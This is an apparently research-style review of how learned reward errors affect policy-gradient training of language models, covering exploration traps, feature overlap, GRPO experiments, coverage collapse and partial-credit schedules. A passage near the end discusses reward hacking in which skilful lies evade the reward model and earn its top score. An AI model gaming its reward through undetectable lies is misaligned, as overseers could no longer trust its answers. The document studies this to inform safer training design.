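- **Rewards.** The target has the highest true reward and the intermediate the second highest, which is above zero. All other answers share one score, which is zero or less. The learned reward scores the intermediate no higher than those other answers.
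- **Features.** The other answers are orthogonal to everything. The inner product of the target and the intermediate, which we call s, is larger than the intermediate's squared length and smaller than the target's. The target's squared length is less than 100 times the intermediate's.
- **Starting policy.** The target is very rare, and the other answers together have a probability of at most 10%.

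The feature assumption means, roughly, that the target has the same features as the intermediate, but more strongly. In the example, a training update on the intermediate that changes its logit by 1 changes the target's by 1.4. The target's logit therefore rises more than the intermediate's when training reinforces the intermediate, and falls more when training penalises the intermediate.

Under these assumptions, training on the true reward gets as close to the best possible reward as desired. The time this takes is at most proportional to one divided by the target's starting probability. Training on the learned reward fails if the overlap is large enough. The condition is

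s > (p · ‖φ(target)‖² + q · ‖φ(intermediate)‖²) / (p + q),

where p is the size of the upward push on the target at the start and q is the size of the downward push on the intermediate. The right-hand side is a weighted average of the two squared lengths. In the example it is 1.31, and the overlap of 1.4 exceeds it. If the target is rarer, p is smaller and the threshold moves down towards the intermediate's squared length, so less overlap is enough to cause the failure.

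When the condition holds, the expected true reward always stays below the target's true reward. The shortfall is at least the gap between the target's and the intermediate's true rewards, multiplied by the intermediate's starting probability. The shortfall remains even with exact gradients, so drawing more samples would not remove it. The proof uses the falling ratio from the example.

The three-answer example illustrates this mechanism, but its starting policy doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions. With the example's rewards and features, the target's starting probability would have to be below about two in ten million, and the default's between 4% and 8%. We could still work out the example's outcome directly because the argument about the ratio holds without these restrictions.

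The theorem's restrictions imply that the intermediate answer starts with a probability of at least 80%, so the theorem only covers a policy that already gives that answer most of the time and is then punished for it. It doesn't cover the assistant that nearly always guesses. The example with a 90% default is a better guide to that assistant, although it is a single worked case and not a general proof.

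### How low the score has to be

The theorem allows the learned reward to score the intermediate level with the other answers, but its condition can't hold in that case. Suppose the intermediate and a single default have the same learned score, and the target's score is higher by g. The average score is then g · π(target) above the shared score. The push on the target is g · π(target) · (1 − π(target)), and the push on the intermediate is −g · π(target) · π(intermediate). Cancelling the common factors, the ratio of target to intermediate falls only if

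(1 − π(target)) · (‖φ(target)‖² − s) < π(intermediate) · (s − ‖φ(intermediate)‖²).

The default has nonzero probability, so π(intermediate) is smaller than 1 − π(target). The inequality can therefore hold only if ‖φ(target)‖² − s is smaller than s − ‖φ(intermediate)‖², so s must be larger than half the sum of the two squared lengths. But by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, s is at most the product of the two lengths, and the product of two numbers is never more than half the sum of their squares. The inequality therefore cannot hold, whatever the features are.

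The theorem therefore predicts a trap only if the reward model scores the intermediate strictly below the default. In the example, the intermediate's score must be below about −0.66, compared with −0.2 for the default. A reward model that scored clumsy admissions the same as guessing would not meet this condition.

The condition is sufficient for a trap but not necessary, so a milder error can still cause one. Suppose the reward model gives the intermediate −0.6. The condition no longer holds, and the ratio of target to intermediate rises slightly at first. But the average score rises too, which raises the threshold the ratio must exceed to keep rising. The threshold overtakes the ratio before time 4. After that, the ratio only falls, and the policy again ends at the default. Still milder errors can slow learning a great deal, even if the policy eventually reaches the target.

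### What the theory leaves out

Shang and colleagues list three simplifications: the policy is linear, the gradients are exact and there is only one prompt. Each could make a real model more or less prone to the trap.

A real network changes its features as it trains. It might learn to separate clumsy admissions from polished ones, so that penalties on one stop affecting the other. But changing features can also make things worse, in ways that a model with fixed features can miss. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. DPO sometimes lowers the probability of the preferred answer, an effect known as *likelihood displacement*. The paper proves that this can't happen in one linear model from earlier work, and argues that an explanation has to include how the network's internal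 representations change.

If the target is rare, most sampled updates penalize the intermediate and include nothing from the target to offset the penalty. Sampled updates equal the exact gradient on average, but a particular run may never draw the rare sample that would have helped.

When trained on many prompts, the assistant might learn to admit ignorance well on some questions and apply that skill to others. It might equally learn from thousands of prompts to avoid admitting doubt.

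Even for linear policies, the half of Theorem 4 that concerns harm has only its proof as support, because Shang and colleagues' simulation of feature overlap trains only on the correct reward.

### Evidence from language models

Researchers do not appear to have run Theorem 4's comparison on a language model, with one run using a learned reward that underrates an intermediate answer and a second run correcting the score. But they have tested the link the theorem depends on, which is that penalising one answer lowers the probability of better answers with similar internal representations.

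Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that samples several answers to the same question and computes each one's advantage relative to the group. Each answer to a mathematics problem scored 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. Every token, or word fragment, in an answer shares that answer's advantage, so correct reasoning in a wrong answer gets the same penalty as the mistake.

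Three small models (0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters) each wrote eight answers per question. For every question with both correct and incorrect answers, the researchers made one training update, measured how much the log-probability of the correct answers had changed, and reset the model. On some questions, the correct answers barely gained or even became less likely, although they had just received a positive reward. When the researchers removed the penalties on wrong answers, the gains were much larger, often several times as large.

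The questions with the smallest gains tended to have wrong answers that were nearly right, or that had the right result in the wrong format. One problem asks how many numbers are both odd and a prime below 30. A wrong answer lists the primes correctly but ends its list of odd numbers at 27, so it misses 29 and counts 8 instead of 9. Penalties on tokens such as "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which any good solution needs, did the most to hold back the correct answer.

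Deng and colleagues also derived a score to predict which questions would gain least. They compute it from inner products between the internal representations of correct and incorrect answers, much like the carry-over term in Proposition 1. The ten questions the score ranked highest included five of the ten with the smallest gains for one model and six for another. A random choice of ten would have included about two.

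To test the cause more directly, the researchers removed the penalty only from the tokens with the most harmful overlap. Correct answers then gained more on every question tested, while removing the penalty from the same number of random tokens helped only a little. In full training runs, reducing the penalty on the harmful tokens raised average benchmark scores by 0.8 to 2.4 points over ordinary GRPO.

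In DPO, *Unintentional Unalignment* found that the number of edits needed to turn one answer in a pair into the other didn't generally indicate likelihood displacement, while a measure based on internal representations did. Lowering the likelihood of one answer can therefore also lower the likelihood of another that looks quite different.

The mathematics experiments support the mechanism, but they don't show a trap. The rewards came from an answer checker rather than a learned reward model, and the models still improved. Ordinary GRPO raised one model's average score from 19.1 to 41.1. Penalties also helped overall, since removing all of them lowered that model's score by 1.3 points and, on some questions, reduced the gain in the probability of correct answers.

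One reason GRPO copes with mistaken penalties on the sound parts of wrong answers is that rewards for correct answers normally offset them, as *TTPO* (2026) points out. The paper's training method applies GRPO only to wrong answers, so it lacks this offset and has to limit the damage by penalising only half of the tokens. In the three-answer example, the target does provide an offset of +0.173, but it is too rare to outweigh the −0.322 from the intermediate.

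A right-or-wrong reward has another safeguard. If none of the eight answers is correct, they all score 0, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that question. A learned reward gives almost every answer a different score, so training can keep favouring confident guesses over clumsy admissions in group after group, even if no polished admission ever appears. A learned reward is therefore more likely than the rewards in these experiments to create the conditions for a trap, though nobody seems to have measured how much more likely.

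The effect can become severe when an answer takes several steps and the whole attempt gets a single score. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, studied models that search for documents before answering a question. A correct final answer scored 1 and a wrong one scored 0. Late in training, about 60% of the wrong attempts began with a search that found the same documents as a correct attempt, so training penalised good first steps. The probability of correct attempts stagnated and then declined, even while the reward was still rising. Ordinary GRPO collapsed within 300 training steps in all four models tested, and the models began to produce random tokens.

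A penalty for lowering the probability of answers that scored average or better kept all four models stable, and it raised the average score of one three-billion-parameter model from 0.336 to 0.441. That is decent evidence that the falling probabilities contributed to the collapse. Shared first steps were not the only reason the probabilities fell, because the search tool returned text unlike the models' own writing, and this also lowered the probability of whatever they wrote next. The collapse also differs from the trap, in which a model continues its default behaviour.

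## When is a low score for intermediate behaviour harmless or helpful?

Shang and colleagues' main result is that a reward model's accurate score for a mediocre answer can delay learning, and that an unfairly low score can shorten the delay. This result applies when the mediocre answer and the best one don't have very similar features. When they do, their Theorem 4 applies, which is the harmful case in the previous section.

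### The pull of a mediocre answer

Under policy gradient, a common answer with a modest advantage can gain probability faster than a rare answer with a large one. Shang and colleagues simulate this with five possible answers whose features are unrelated. The best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and three bad ones have −1. In one run, the best answer starts at 5% probability and the mediocre one at 50%, so the average reward is 0.

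| Answer | Starting probability | Push if the mediocre answer scores 0.8 | Push if it scores −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.05 | +0.050 | +0.095 |
| Mediocre | 0.50 | +0.400 | −0.050 |
| Each bad answer | 0.15 | −0.150 | −0.015 |

With accurate scores, the mediocre answer's logit rises eight times as fast as the best answer's. Because probabilities must sum to 1, the best answer becomes less likely even though it has the largest advantage. After 100 updates at the simulation's learning rate of 0.1 (time 10), the mediocre answer has a probability of 93% and the best answer 1.4%.

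Learning then almost stops. The average reward is close to 0.8, so the mediocre answer is barely above average, and the best answer is too rare for its probability to grow quickly. If we follow the same equations further, the best answer's probability falls to a low of about 0.02%, and it becomes dominant only around time 35,000, after about 350,000 updates. If the mediocre answer scores −1 instead, the best answer is the only one above average, and its probability passes 90% by about time 15.

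Shang and colleagues prove a general version (Theorem 1, stated in full as Theorem 2). With accurate scores, getting within a fixed distance of the best possible reward takes time at least of order q^(−14/13), where q is the best answer's starting probability. If the mediocre answer scores as low as the bad ones, it takes time at most of order q^(−1). The difference between these times grows without limit as q shrinks.

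The proof follows the same course as the simulation:

1. While the mediocre answer gains faster, the best answer's probability falls.
2. This continues until all the other answers together have a probability of order q^(14/13) or less, so the best answer is now rarer than it was at the start.
3. The gradient is at most proportional to that leftover probability, so leaving the mediocre answer takes at least about q^(−14/13) units of time.
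4. With the low score, only the best answer is ever above average. It gains from the beginning, and a time of order 1/q is enough.

The theorem shows that the delay can be arbitrarily long, but the simulation is better evidence that the problem arises at realistic probabilities. The simulation used q values of 5%, 10% and 15%, and Shang and colleagues found the same pattern when they estimated gradients from samples. With the simulation's rewards, the theorem's assumptions require q to be below about one in a million and the bad answers to start at 4% to 8% in total, which leaves the mediocre answer with more than 90%. The theorem's two bounds also differ only by a factor of q^(−1/13), apart from constants, and the constants are unfavourable. For a permitted shortfall of 0.1, the bounds don't separate until q is around 10^−78.

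An existing check based on reward variance would lead to the wrong choice of reward function here. Earlier work had shown that policy gradient is slow when a reward varies little across the policy's outputs. At the start of the simulation, the accurate reward has a variance of 0.82 and the distorted one only 0.19, but the accurate reward trains more slowly because its variance collapses later, once nearly every sample is the same mediocre answer.

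### Similar, unrelated and opposed answers

These results assume that reinforcing the mediocre answer does not directly change the best answer's logit. Shang and colleagues also ran the simulation with accurate rewards while varying the overlap between the two answers' feature vectors. The best answer's vector had length 1.5, the others had length 1, and the inner product of the best and mediocre vectors was −1.06, 0 or 1.06. The table shows how fast the best answer's probability changes at the start, relative to its size. We added the low-score column, using the same formula.

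| Best and mediocre answers | Mediocre answer scores 0.8 | Mediocre answer scores −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed features | −40% per unit of time | +34% |
| Unrelated features | −3% | +23% |
| Similar features | +35% | +13% |

A low score helps in the first two cases. In the third, it slows learning but doesn't create a trap, because the mediocre answer scores the same as the bad ones, and the trap in the previous section required a score strictly below the default's.

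When two answers have opposed features, reinforcing one directly lowers the other's logit. For instance, a model that learns to hedge every sentence might move away from the plain, committed answer that users like best. Theorem 3 in Shang and colleagues' paper shows that, for such answers, the minimum delay grows faster as q shrinks, with an exponent between −14/13 and −15/13.

The delay can be permanent. Their Proposition 3 describes starting policies for which the average true reward never exceeds the mediocre answer's, although some setting of the weights would make the best answer almost certain. In these policies, the mediocre answer is the most likely, the best answer is rarer than a bad one, and the weights initially point away from the best answer. The reward contains no error, so this is not an exploration trap as defined here. An error that scored the mediocre answer as low as the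 bad ones would help, because every push would then make the best answer more likely or its rivals less likely.

A policy can stay stuck permanently under an accurate reward and escape under an inaccurate one, so the size of the error alone isn't enough to predict which will happen.

### Errors that hardly matter

Shang and colleagues also describe two kinds of error they call *benign*, meaning the errors have little effect on how the true reward grows.

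A wrong score is mostly harmless when it lies below the policy's starting average. With exact gradients the average never falls, so an answer that starts below it stays below it, and the answer's own contribution to each update always pushes its probability down. It therefore makes little difference whether the reward model scores a useless answer at −0.6 or −1. This is reported to hold "generally", as long as the features fit the scores reasonably well and the answer isn't the best one.

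An exploration trap occurs when that condition fails. In the three-answer example, the clumsy admission's score of −1 is below the starting average of −0.54, so by its score alone the error would count as benign. It does harm because the clumsy answer shares features with the polished one. Anyone who wants to dismiss a reward-model error as benign has to check for this kind of overlap first.

The other benign error is a wrong score for an answer that the policy almost never produces. Proposition 2 compares a policy trained on the true reward with one trained on a reward that is wrong only for a rare set of answers. If the set is rare enough, the two policies stay as close together as desired up to a chosen time T. This holds even with exact gradients, which include every answer, because each answer's contribution to the gradient is proportional to its probability.

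How rare an answer must be depends heavily on how long training lasts. The permitted probability shrinks in proportion to e^(−10B²T), where B is the length of the longest feature vector and T is the training time. With B = 1, this factor is about 1 in 22,000 at time 1 and 1 in 10^43 at time 10. The guarantee is deliberately conservative, and real policies may stay close for much longer. Still, it doesn't show that errors on rare answers are harmless over a whole training run. If clumsy admissions start out rare, a low score for them does little harm at first, but an accurate score could have made them common later.

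A reward model can delay learning by scoring a common bad answer too high, as well as by scoring a useful intermediate one too low. If the bad answer gets a middling score, above the policy's average but below the best answer's top score, the policy can stall on it in exactly the same way as in the main result.

### Coverage collapse

A policy can lose its best answer even if it often produces that answer at the start. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study this in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* using *coverage*, which they measure as the expected number of samples needed to draw a best answer, averaged over prompts. A low number means good coverage.

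Their Theorem 2.1 concerns REINFORCE, the basic form of policy gradient from which PPO and GRPO derive. The setting is very favourable. There is one prompt, every answer has its own logit, the gradients are exact, and the starting policy needs at most six samples on average to produce a best answer. Thirty samples from it would miss the best answer less than once in 200 attempts. For any permitted shortfall ε up to 1/64, they construct a reward for which the following happens:

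- The average reward rises throughout training.
- At some point the expected number of samples needed to find a best answer nevertheless grows to about e^(c/√ε), where c is a constant.
- The number of updates before the policy stays within ε of the best reward is at least proportional to that number, divided by the learning rate and by √ε.

Reducing the permitted shortfall from 1% to 0.25% doubles the exponent, which roughly squares the waiting time. Huang and colleagues call this *coverage collapse*. Like the stall on a mediocre answer, it can happen even when the reward has no mistakes.

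A KL penalty that ties the policy to its starting point doesn't prevent the collapse. A strong penalty keeps the policy too close to that starting point to become nearly optimal. For the policy to get within ε of optimal, the penalty's weight β must be of order ε or smaller, and a penalty that weak starts to raise the best answer's probability again only once that answer has become exponentially rare.

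One could try to repair this by scoring the mediocre answers lower. Huang and colleagues leave the scores alone and change the reference policy in the KL penalty. Their method, *approximate policy mirror descent*, has four steps:

1. Take the current policy as the reference. At the start, this is the model before RL.
2. Look for the policy that maximises expected reward minus β times the KL distance from this reference, with β large enough to keep the search local.
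3. Approach that policy with a number of gradient steps.
4. Make the result the new reference and return to the second step.

In the second step, the exact solution multiplies each answer's probability by e^(score/β) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. After t rounds of exact solutions, an answer's probability is proportional to

starting probability × e^(t · score/β).

In every round, the highest-scoring answer becomes more likely relative to every other answer, so its coverage never gets worse. Each round changes the policy only slightly, but the changes add up because the anchor moves too. After t rounds, the shortfall in reward is at most β · log(C)/t, where C is the expected number of samples the starting policy needs to produce the highest-scoring answer. With C = 6 and β = 1, the shortfall drops to 0.01 or less within 180 rounds.

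Real training only approximates each solution, and the errors could build up. Theorem 3.1 shows that they don't if every round ends close enough to its exact solution. The shortfall is then at most β · log(2C)/T after T rounds, and for most prompts the policy always produces a best answer at least half as often as the starting policy did. But the theorem requires very high accuracy. In the same example, it requires 249 rounds, each ending within a KL distance of about 6 × 10^−9 of the exact solution.

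For linear softmax policies whose reward is also a linear function of the features, Huang and colleagues prove that a simplified version of PPO with resets meets the requirement. The number of gradient steps it needs grows in proportion to C/ε³, apart from logarithmic factors and a factor for the size of the features and rewards. On the construction that defeats REINFORCE, the resets reduce the number of steps from exponential to polynomial. In their simulation, which uses a modified version of the construction and resets the reference every 100 gradient steps, coverage improves steadily, while plain REINFORCE stays on a long plateau.

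Resets can also help a learner escape the exploration trap, although the paper doesn't discuss this. Under the formula for exact rounds, the highest-scoring answer gains probability however badly the reward model scores the others, and in an exploration trap that answer is the target. In the three-answer example, with β = 7, exact rounds would raise the target from 5% to 50% in 14 resets and to 98% in 35, even with the clumsy admission still at −1. So that trap is strict for plain policy gradient but not for every learner.

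This escape requires more than one gradient step between resets. The gradient of the KL penalty is zero at the reference, so the first step after each reset is the same as in plain policy gradient, and resetting after every step gives no benefit. The policy also has to be flexible enough to represent the solution to each round. The policy in the ten-step chain, with its one shared probability p, is not flexible enough, because no single value of p can make finishing more likely while making the first few advances less likely. Finally, the learner still has to sample the target.

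Several large training projects already reset their references. Huang and colleagues cite DeepSeek's training procedures, the Kimi models, and ProRL, a recipe for unusually long RL runs. ProRL's developers found that a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference could come to dominate training and slow it down. These projects changed many things at once, so their success is weak evidence that resets in particular help.

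### Half credit for half the task

Shang and colleagues tested how strongly mediocre answers attract real language models, using IFBench, a benchmark of writing instructions that a program can check. They added the same pair of instructions to each of 4,000 ordinary prompts. One pair required the response to start with a verb and each word to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. Another pair required exactly 13 numbers and a new line for every word.

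They then trained Qwen3-1.7B on each pair with GRPO for 1,000 steps, sampling 96 responses to each prompt. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each satisfied instruction. The other gave 1 for satisfying both instructions and 0 otherwise.

If the model initially satisfied one instruction much more often than the other, half credit could train it to follow only the easier one. Suppose, for example, that the model follows the easy instruction half the time and the hard one 2% of the time, independently. Under half credit, the average reward is 0.26. Responses that follow only the easy instruction have an advantage of 0.24 and make up 49% of samples, so their total reinforcement (advantage times frequency) is about 0.118. Responses that follow both have an advantage of 0.74 but make up only 1% of samples, so their total is about 0.007. If only full success earns credit, responses that follow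 just the easy instruction score slightly below average, and only responses that follow both are reinforced.

In these lopsided cases, the all-or-nothing reward taught the model both instructions in about half of the runs and neither in the rest, whereas half credit almost always taught it one. Success with the all-or-nothing reward depended on whether fully correct responses turned up often enough early on. Even runs with the same random seed could differ, because GPU computations aren't perfectly repeatable.

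When the model initially satisfied both instructions about equally often, both rewards tended to work well. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct behaved similarly on their own pairs of instructions.

However, the starting probabilities don't fully predict whether half credit will work. In Appendix C.3, Shang and colleagues report two pairs of instructions for which Qwen3-1.7B initially satisfied one instruction far more often than the other, yet learned both quickly under half credit. One pair asked for every standard punctuation mark and at least seven names from a list. The other asked for a verb at the start and the multiples of 7 between 10 and 50. The all-or-nothing reward also worked for one of these pairs but failed for the other. They observe that this reward often fails when the model almost never satisfies both instructions at the start of training.

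Learning one instruction may have made the other easier in these cases, as we would expect if the two had similar features, but the experiment didn't measure features. Shang and colleagues chose the pairs to illustrate different outcomes, so the results show that half credit can backfire, but not how often. The rewards also came from rules, not from a learned reward model.

### Partial credit first, full correctness later

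With all-or-nothing rewards, GRPO has nothing to learn from if the model never succeeds. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *RL Grokking Recipe* and found a use for partial credit that is surprisingly consistent with the evidence against it.

They built coding tasks from Manufactoria, an old puzzle game in which the player designs a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. To make sure no model could have memorised solutions, they invented a programming language for the game and wrote new puzzles. In the HAS family of puzzles, the factory must accept exactly those robots whose tape contains a given sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each.

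A program passes if it handles every test case correctly. Sun and colleagues compared three rewards:

- **Full passes only.** Training stagnated, since no program ever earned a reward.
- **The share of test cases passed.** The reward rose at first but levelled off after about 100 steps. Fewer than one program in 10,000 passed every test.
- **The share of test cases first, then full passes only.** After the switch, the full-pass rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps. Then it shot up, and the trained model solved essentially the whole family.

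They call this sudden jump *grokking*, a term for abrupt improvement after a long period with little visible progress.

Training on partial credit alone stalled at half-working programs, as the theory of mediocre outputs would suggest. Before it stalled, though, it raised the full-pass rate from almost zero to a level at which sampling could find successes. Each training step drew 768 programs, 16 for each of 48 puzzles. About one group of 16 in 600 contains a success when the full-pass rate is 0.01%, compared with one in 13 when it is 0.5%. Once successes are that frequent, partial credit is no longer needed, and removing it gives half-working programs the low score that helps in Shang and colleagues' theorems.

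The plateau after the switch is a concern for anyone who ends runs early, because for 450 steps this run looked much like a failed one. Sun and colleagues report that 1,000 steps took about three days on 16 high-end GPUs.

The same long wait and sudden jump occurred with a larger model, Nemotron-14B, and in other puzzle families. A warm-up also helped when the model already succeeded occasionally. On REGEX, a family of pattern-matching puzzles, 100 steps of partial credit made later training faster and steadier than training with full-pass rewards from the start.

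The recipe failed on PREPEND, a harder family. The share of test cases passed rose a little and then levelled off, while full passes stayed at zero. Passing more tests had apparently not brought the model closer to a full solution, so the second stage had nothing to reinforce.

Another of their experiments separates intermediate behaviour from behaviour that is merely easier. They tried to prepare the model for HAS by training it on other puzzle families instead of giving partial credit. After the same basic puzzles, one model practised REGEX and another practised COMPR, in which the colours stand for the digits of a number and the factory has to compare it with a threshold. The two families are about equally difficult. The model that practised REGEX then mastered HAS almost completely, while the one that practised COMPR stayed at a low pass rate. HAS requires recognising a pattern but not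 comparing numbers, so only REGEX was an intermediate step towards it.

### Which result applies

The results conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different situations. The most important differences are whether reinforcing the middling answer also makes the target more likely, and whether the policy already produces the target often enough to learn from it.

| Middling answer's effect on the target | Policy already samples the target | Policy almost never samples the target |
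|---|---|---|
| Makes it more likely (similar features) | Score it accurately. A low score slows learning, and one below the default's can cause a trap. | Give partial credit, then withdraw it once successes appear. |
| Little effect (unrelated features) | A low score speeds learning. Reference resets may do the same without distorting the scores. | Neither score leads to the target. Partial credit mainly produces more middling answers. |
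| Makes it less likely (opposed features) | A low score helps most, and plain policy gradient may never succeed without it. | Partial credit leads away from the target. |

The middle column is based mostly on theorems and small simulations. In the right-hand column, the advice for similar features comes from Sun and colleagues' experiments, and the rest is inference. No one measured feature similarity in the IFBench or Manufactoria experiments, so assigning them to a row is interpretation. Different kinds of answers may also get the same middling score. For example, two programs may each pass 60% of the tests, even though one needs a single correction and the other uses a method that can never work.

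A designer who starts with partial credit and withdraws it later needs to know when the target behaviour has become common enough to appear in samples. This is easy to tell if a program can check for success, but much harder with a learned reward, because a top score may mean either that the policy has found the target or that it has found a flaw in the reward model.

### Barriers that designers want

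A low score for intermediate behaviour can be helpful when learning the better behaviour would cause too much harm. For example, an agent that maintains a live database might be able to learn a faster way to reorganise it, but only by botching the job several times first. The designers may prefer that it never learns the faster way, and a heavy penalty for botched attempts can keep it from doing so. This isn't an exploration trap, because losing a customer's data really is worse than working slowly, so the low score is accurate.

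A barrier could even protect against reward hacking. Suppose a reward model scores clumsy lies well below honest answers but gives skilful lies its highest score because it can't detect them. If the two kinds of lie share enough features, punishing clumsy lies can also lower the probability of skilful ones. The mechanism is the same as in the three-answer example, except that here the highest-scoring answer is undesirable.

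Designers can't count on this effect without knowing how the network represents the two kinds of lie. If the two have unrelated or opposed features, the low score for clumsy lies has the effect that Shang and colleagues call beneficial. It removes a competitor, so the policy moves faster towards the top-scoring answer, which here is the skilful lie.

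## Why would a learned reward underrate intermediate behaviour?

We built the errors into our examples by subtracting 0.05 for each advance in the ten-step chain and scoring the clumsy admission −1 in the three-answer policy. A real reward model could acquire similar errors in three ways. Its training data may contain too little intermediate behaviour, its developers may deliberately make it cautious about unfamiliar answers, or the judges it learned from may dislike hesitation. Researchers have measured the dislike of hesitation several times. Caution lowers scores by design, but nobody seems to have tested whether it traps a learner. The evidence that missing data causes such errors comes mainly from one experiment, and the explanation for its result hasn't been tested.

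### Too few comparisons in the middle

Very different rewards can fit the same comparisons. Suppose judges in the ten-step chain compare only finished attempts with immediate quits. A reward that subtracts 0.05 for each advance and gives 1.5 for finishing totals 1 for a finished attempt, as the true reward does, so it fits every comparison equally well. But the slope of its expected return at p = 0.5 is −0.17, so the agent learns to quit.

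Comparisons that include unfinished attempts could expose the error, but only in large numbers. Stopping after five advances has the same true value as quitting at once, so judges who follow the Bradley–Terry formula would choose each equally often. Under the flawed reward, they would choose the unfinished attempt 44% of the time. Telling 44% from 50% with reasonable confidence (two standard errors) takes about 260 such comparisons. In the original chain, where finishing earns 1, a penalty of 0.005 per step is just enough to turn the slope negative, and detecting that penalty takes about 26,000 comparisons.

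This doesn't explain why the error would be a penalty and not a bonus, since missing data leaves scores uncertain in both directions. But the errors can become lopsided when the agent's own behaviour supplies the training data. An agent moves towards overrated behaviour and produces more of it, so judges see it and can correct its score. It moves away from underrated behaviour, which then seldom reaches the judges. (Exploration can supply the missing labels, as a later section explains.)

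McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, ran the experiment that comes closest to showing this problem. They trained a reward model alongside an agent, the *sampler*, whose behaviour supplied the clips for comparison. They then froze the reward model and used it to train a new agent, the *relearner*, from a random start. In a *relearning failure*, the relearner does badly on the true reward although the sampler did well.

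Their main task was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged robot earns true reward for running fast, minus a penalty for effort. A program that knew the true reward labelled 2,000 pairs of 50-step clips for each reward model. The settings differed in how long the sampler trained in total, from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each setting, the researchers trained ten reward models and five relearners per model, for a total of 50 retraining runs.

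The samplers got better with more training, but their relearners got worse. In an example from the 8-million-step setting, the clips were concentrated in high-reward running, whereas in the 1-million-step setting they covered the whole range of rewards. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model overfitted to good running and was trained on too few comparisons from the transition between low and high reward. Such a model would give poor guidance to an agent that can't run yet.

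An exploration trap could look like this, but the explanation is only their hypothesis. They did not add clips from the transition and retrain, or report whether the reward model scored a beginner's movements too low. It's also unclear whether good running still had the highest learned score, as a trap requires.

Their experiments in small grids don't strengthen the case. In a 10×10 grid, longer sampler training did not make the relearners worse. McKinney and colleagues suspect that a sampler in such a simple world either finds the best policy or fails completely, which leaves little room for a gradual decline. In a larger grid with two rooms, where the agent should stay in the inner one, relearners often failed for the opposite reason. The sampler had rarely visited the outer room, and with so little data the reward model scored some of its squares far too high. Overrated states like these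 lead to reward hacking. Averaging five reward models removed the failures.

Relearning can also succeed. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, started from a flawed hand-written reward and learned a correction from comparisons between the current agent's behaviour and that of a reference policy. They then used the repaired rewards to train new agents from scratch in simulations of motorway traffic, pandemic lockdowns and insulin dosing, and the agents came close to the best possible performance in all three. Much longer training did no harm in the first two simulations but eventually made the insulin agent worse.

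This method has an advantage over learning a reward from scratch, because the hand-written reward already covers situations that no judge has compared. It also worked with rewards that were too low for good behaviour. In a grid where the agent should water tomatoes, the researchers penalised visits to three of the nine tomato squares. The method still came close to the best performance, but it needed more comparisons than with an overoptimistic reward. In the traffic simulation, one round of comparisons repaired a reward that ignored vehicle speed. As in McKinney's experiments, a program supplied the labels.

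A control experiment by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues shows more clearly how missing comparisons can lead to underrating. They used the standard fitting procedure in the tomato grid. The reference policy, which waters only some of the tomatoes, won most of the early comparisons, so the fit raised the scores along its route. New agents copied that route and ignored the tomatoes on the other side of the grid, which had become less attractive by comparison although nobody had marked them down. This isn't quite an exploration trap, because the learned reward also underrated the best behaviour. Still, it shows that raising the scores of familiar behaviour can be enough to keep an agent from something better.

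### Caution on purpose

Developers have good reason to distrust high scores for unfamiliar answers. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small reward models to imitate a larger one, which stood in for human judgement. The small models agreed with the large one about which of two answers was better 76% of the time when the answers contained only tokens supported by the small models' training data, and 58% of the time when they contained unsupported tokens. Answers with unsupported tokens also became more common as the language model trained. If the scores of such answers are little better than guesses, some will be far too high, and training will steer the language model towards those answers.

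*Ensemble pessimism* guards against this by training several reward models and lowering the reward when they disagree. One version uses the lowest of their scores, and another subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. A developer could get a similar effect from the reward models in *RewardUQ* (2026) by training on the lower confidence bound they output for each score, which discourages unfamiliar answers. The models also output an upper bound, and training on that encourages unfamiliar answers instead.

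Pessimism can create a trap even when the reward models are right on average. Suppose four models give the same scores to polished admissions and confident guesses, but score the clumsy admission at 2.2, 1.6, 0.4 and −1. The average is 0.8, its true reward. Taking the lowest score instead gives −1, the value that trapped the three-answer policy. Subtracting the variance, 1.5, from the average gives −0.7, which is also low enough to trap the policy.

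This requires training data that cover both ends of the path better than the middle, which seems possible if the data mix a model's ordinary answers with polished ones by experts. If polished admissions are also unfamiliar, pessimism lowers their score too. They may then no longer score highest, and if so, the reward steers the agent away from the target itself.

Dai and colleagues developed *behaviour-supported policy optimisation* (BSPO) partly because pessimism can distort the scores of familiar answers. They argue that ensembles, KL penalties and similar methods change these scores as well as those of unfamiliar answers, which can make the final policy worse. In BSPO, the reward model also learns to predict the next token in its own training data. A token without support there gets the lowest possible value, whatever comes after it. Supported tokens keep their usual values as long as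 the policy uses only supported ones. Dai and colleagues prove that such a policy keeps improving until it is the best policy that uses only supported tokens.

In their experiments, BSPO achieved the highest score from the large reward model with all three sizes of small reward model. This fits their argument, but it could also be because the ensembles failed to stop the language model from exploiting errors on unfamiliar answers.

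BSPO can still block useful intermediate behaviour, because if the only way to a better answer goes through an unfamiliar phrase, it rules out the better answer too. Its guarantee also assumes that the policy can change each choice independently. But in a neural network, discouraging unfamiliar clumsy admissions could make familiar polished ones less likely too, through the carry-over described earlier.

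Developers can also overcorrect a reward model for a particular exploit. Older reward models often favoured long answers, so the developers of newer ones tried to remove that preference. In tests on school mathematics in *One Bias After Another*, four newer models scored a concise correct answer above a wrong one in 75% to 85% of cases. When the correct answer was nearly three times as long, the figure dropped to between 56% and 71%. A model that is learning to explain its reasoning may well ramble at first, and these reward models would often score its correct answers below concise wrong ones.

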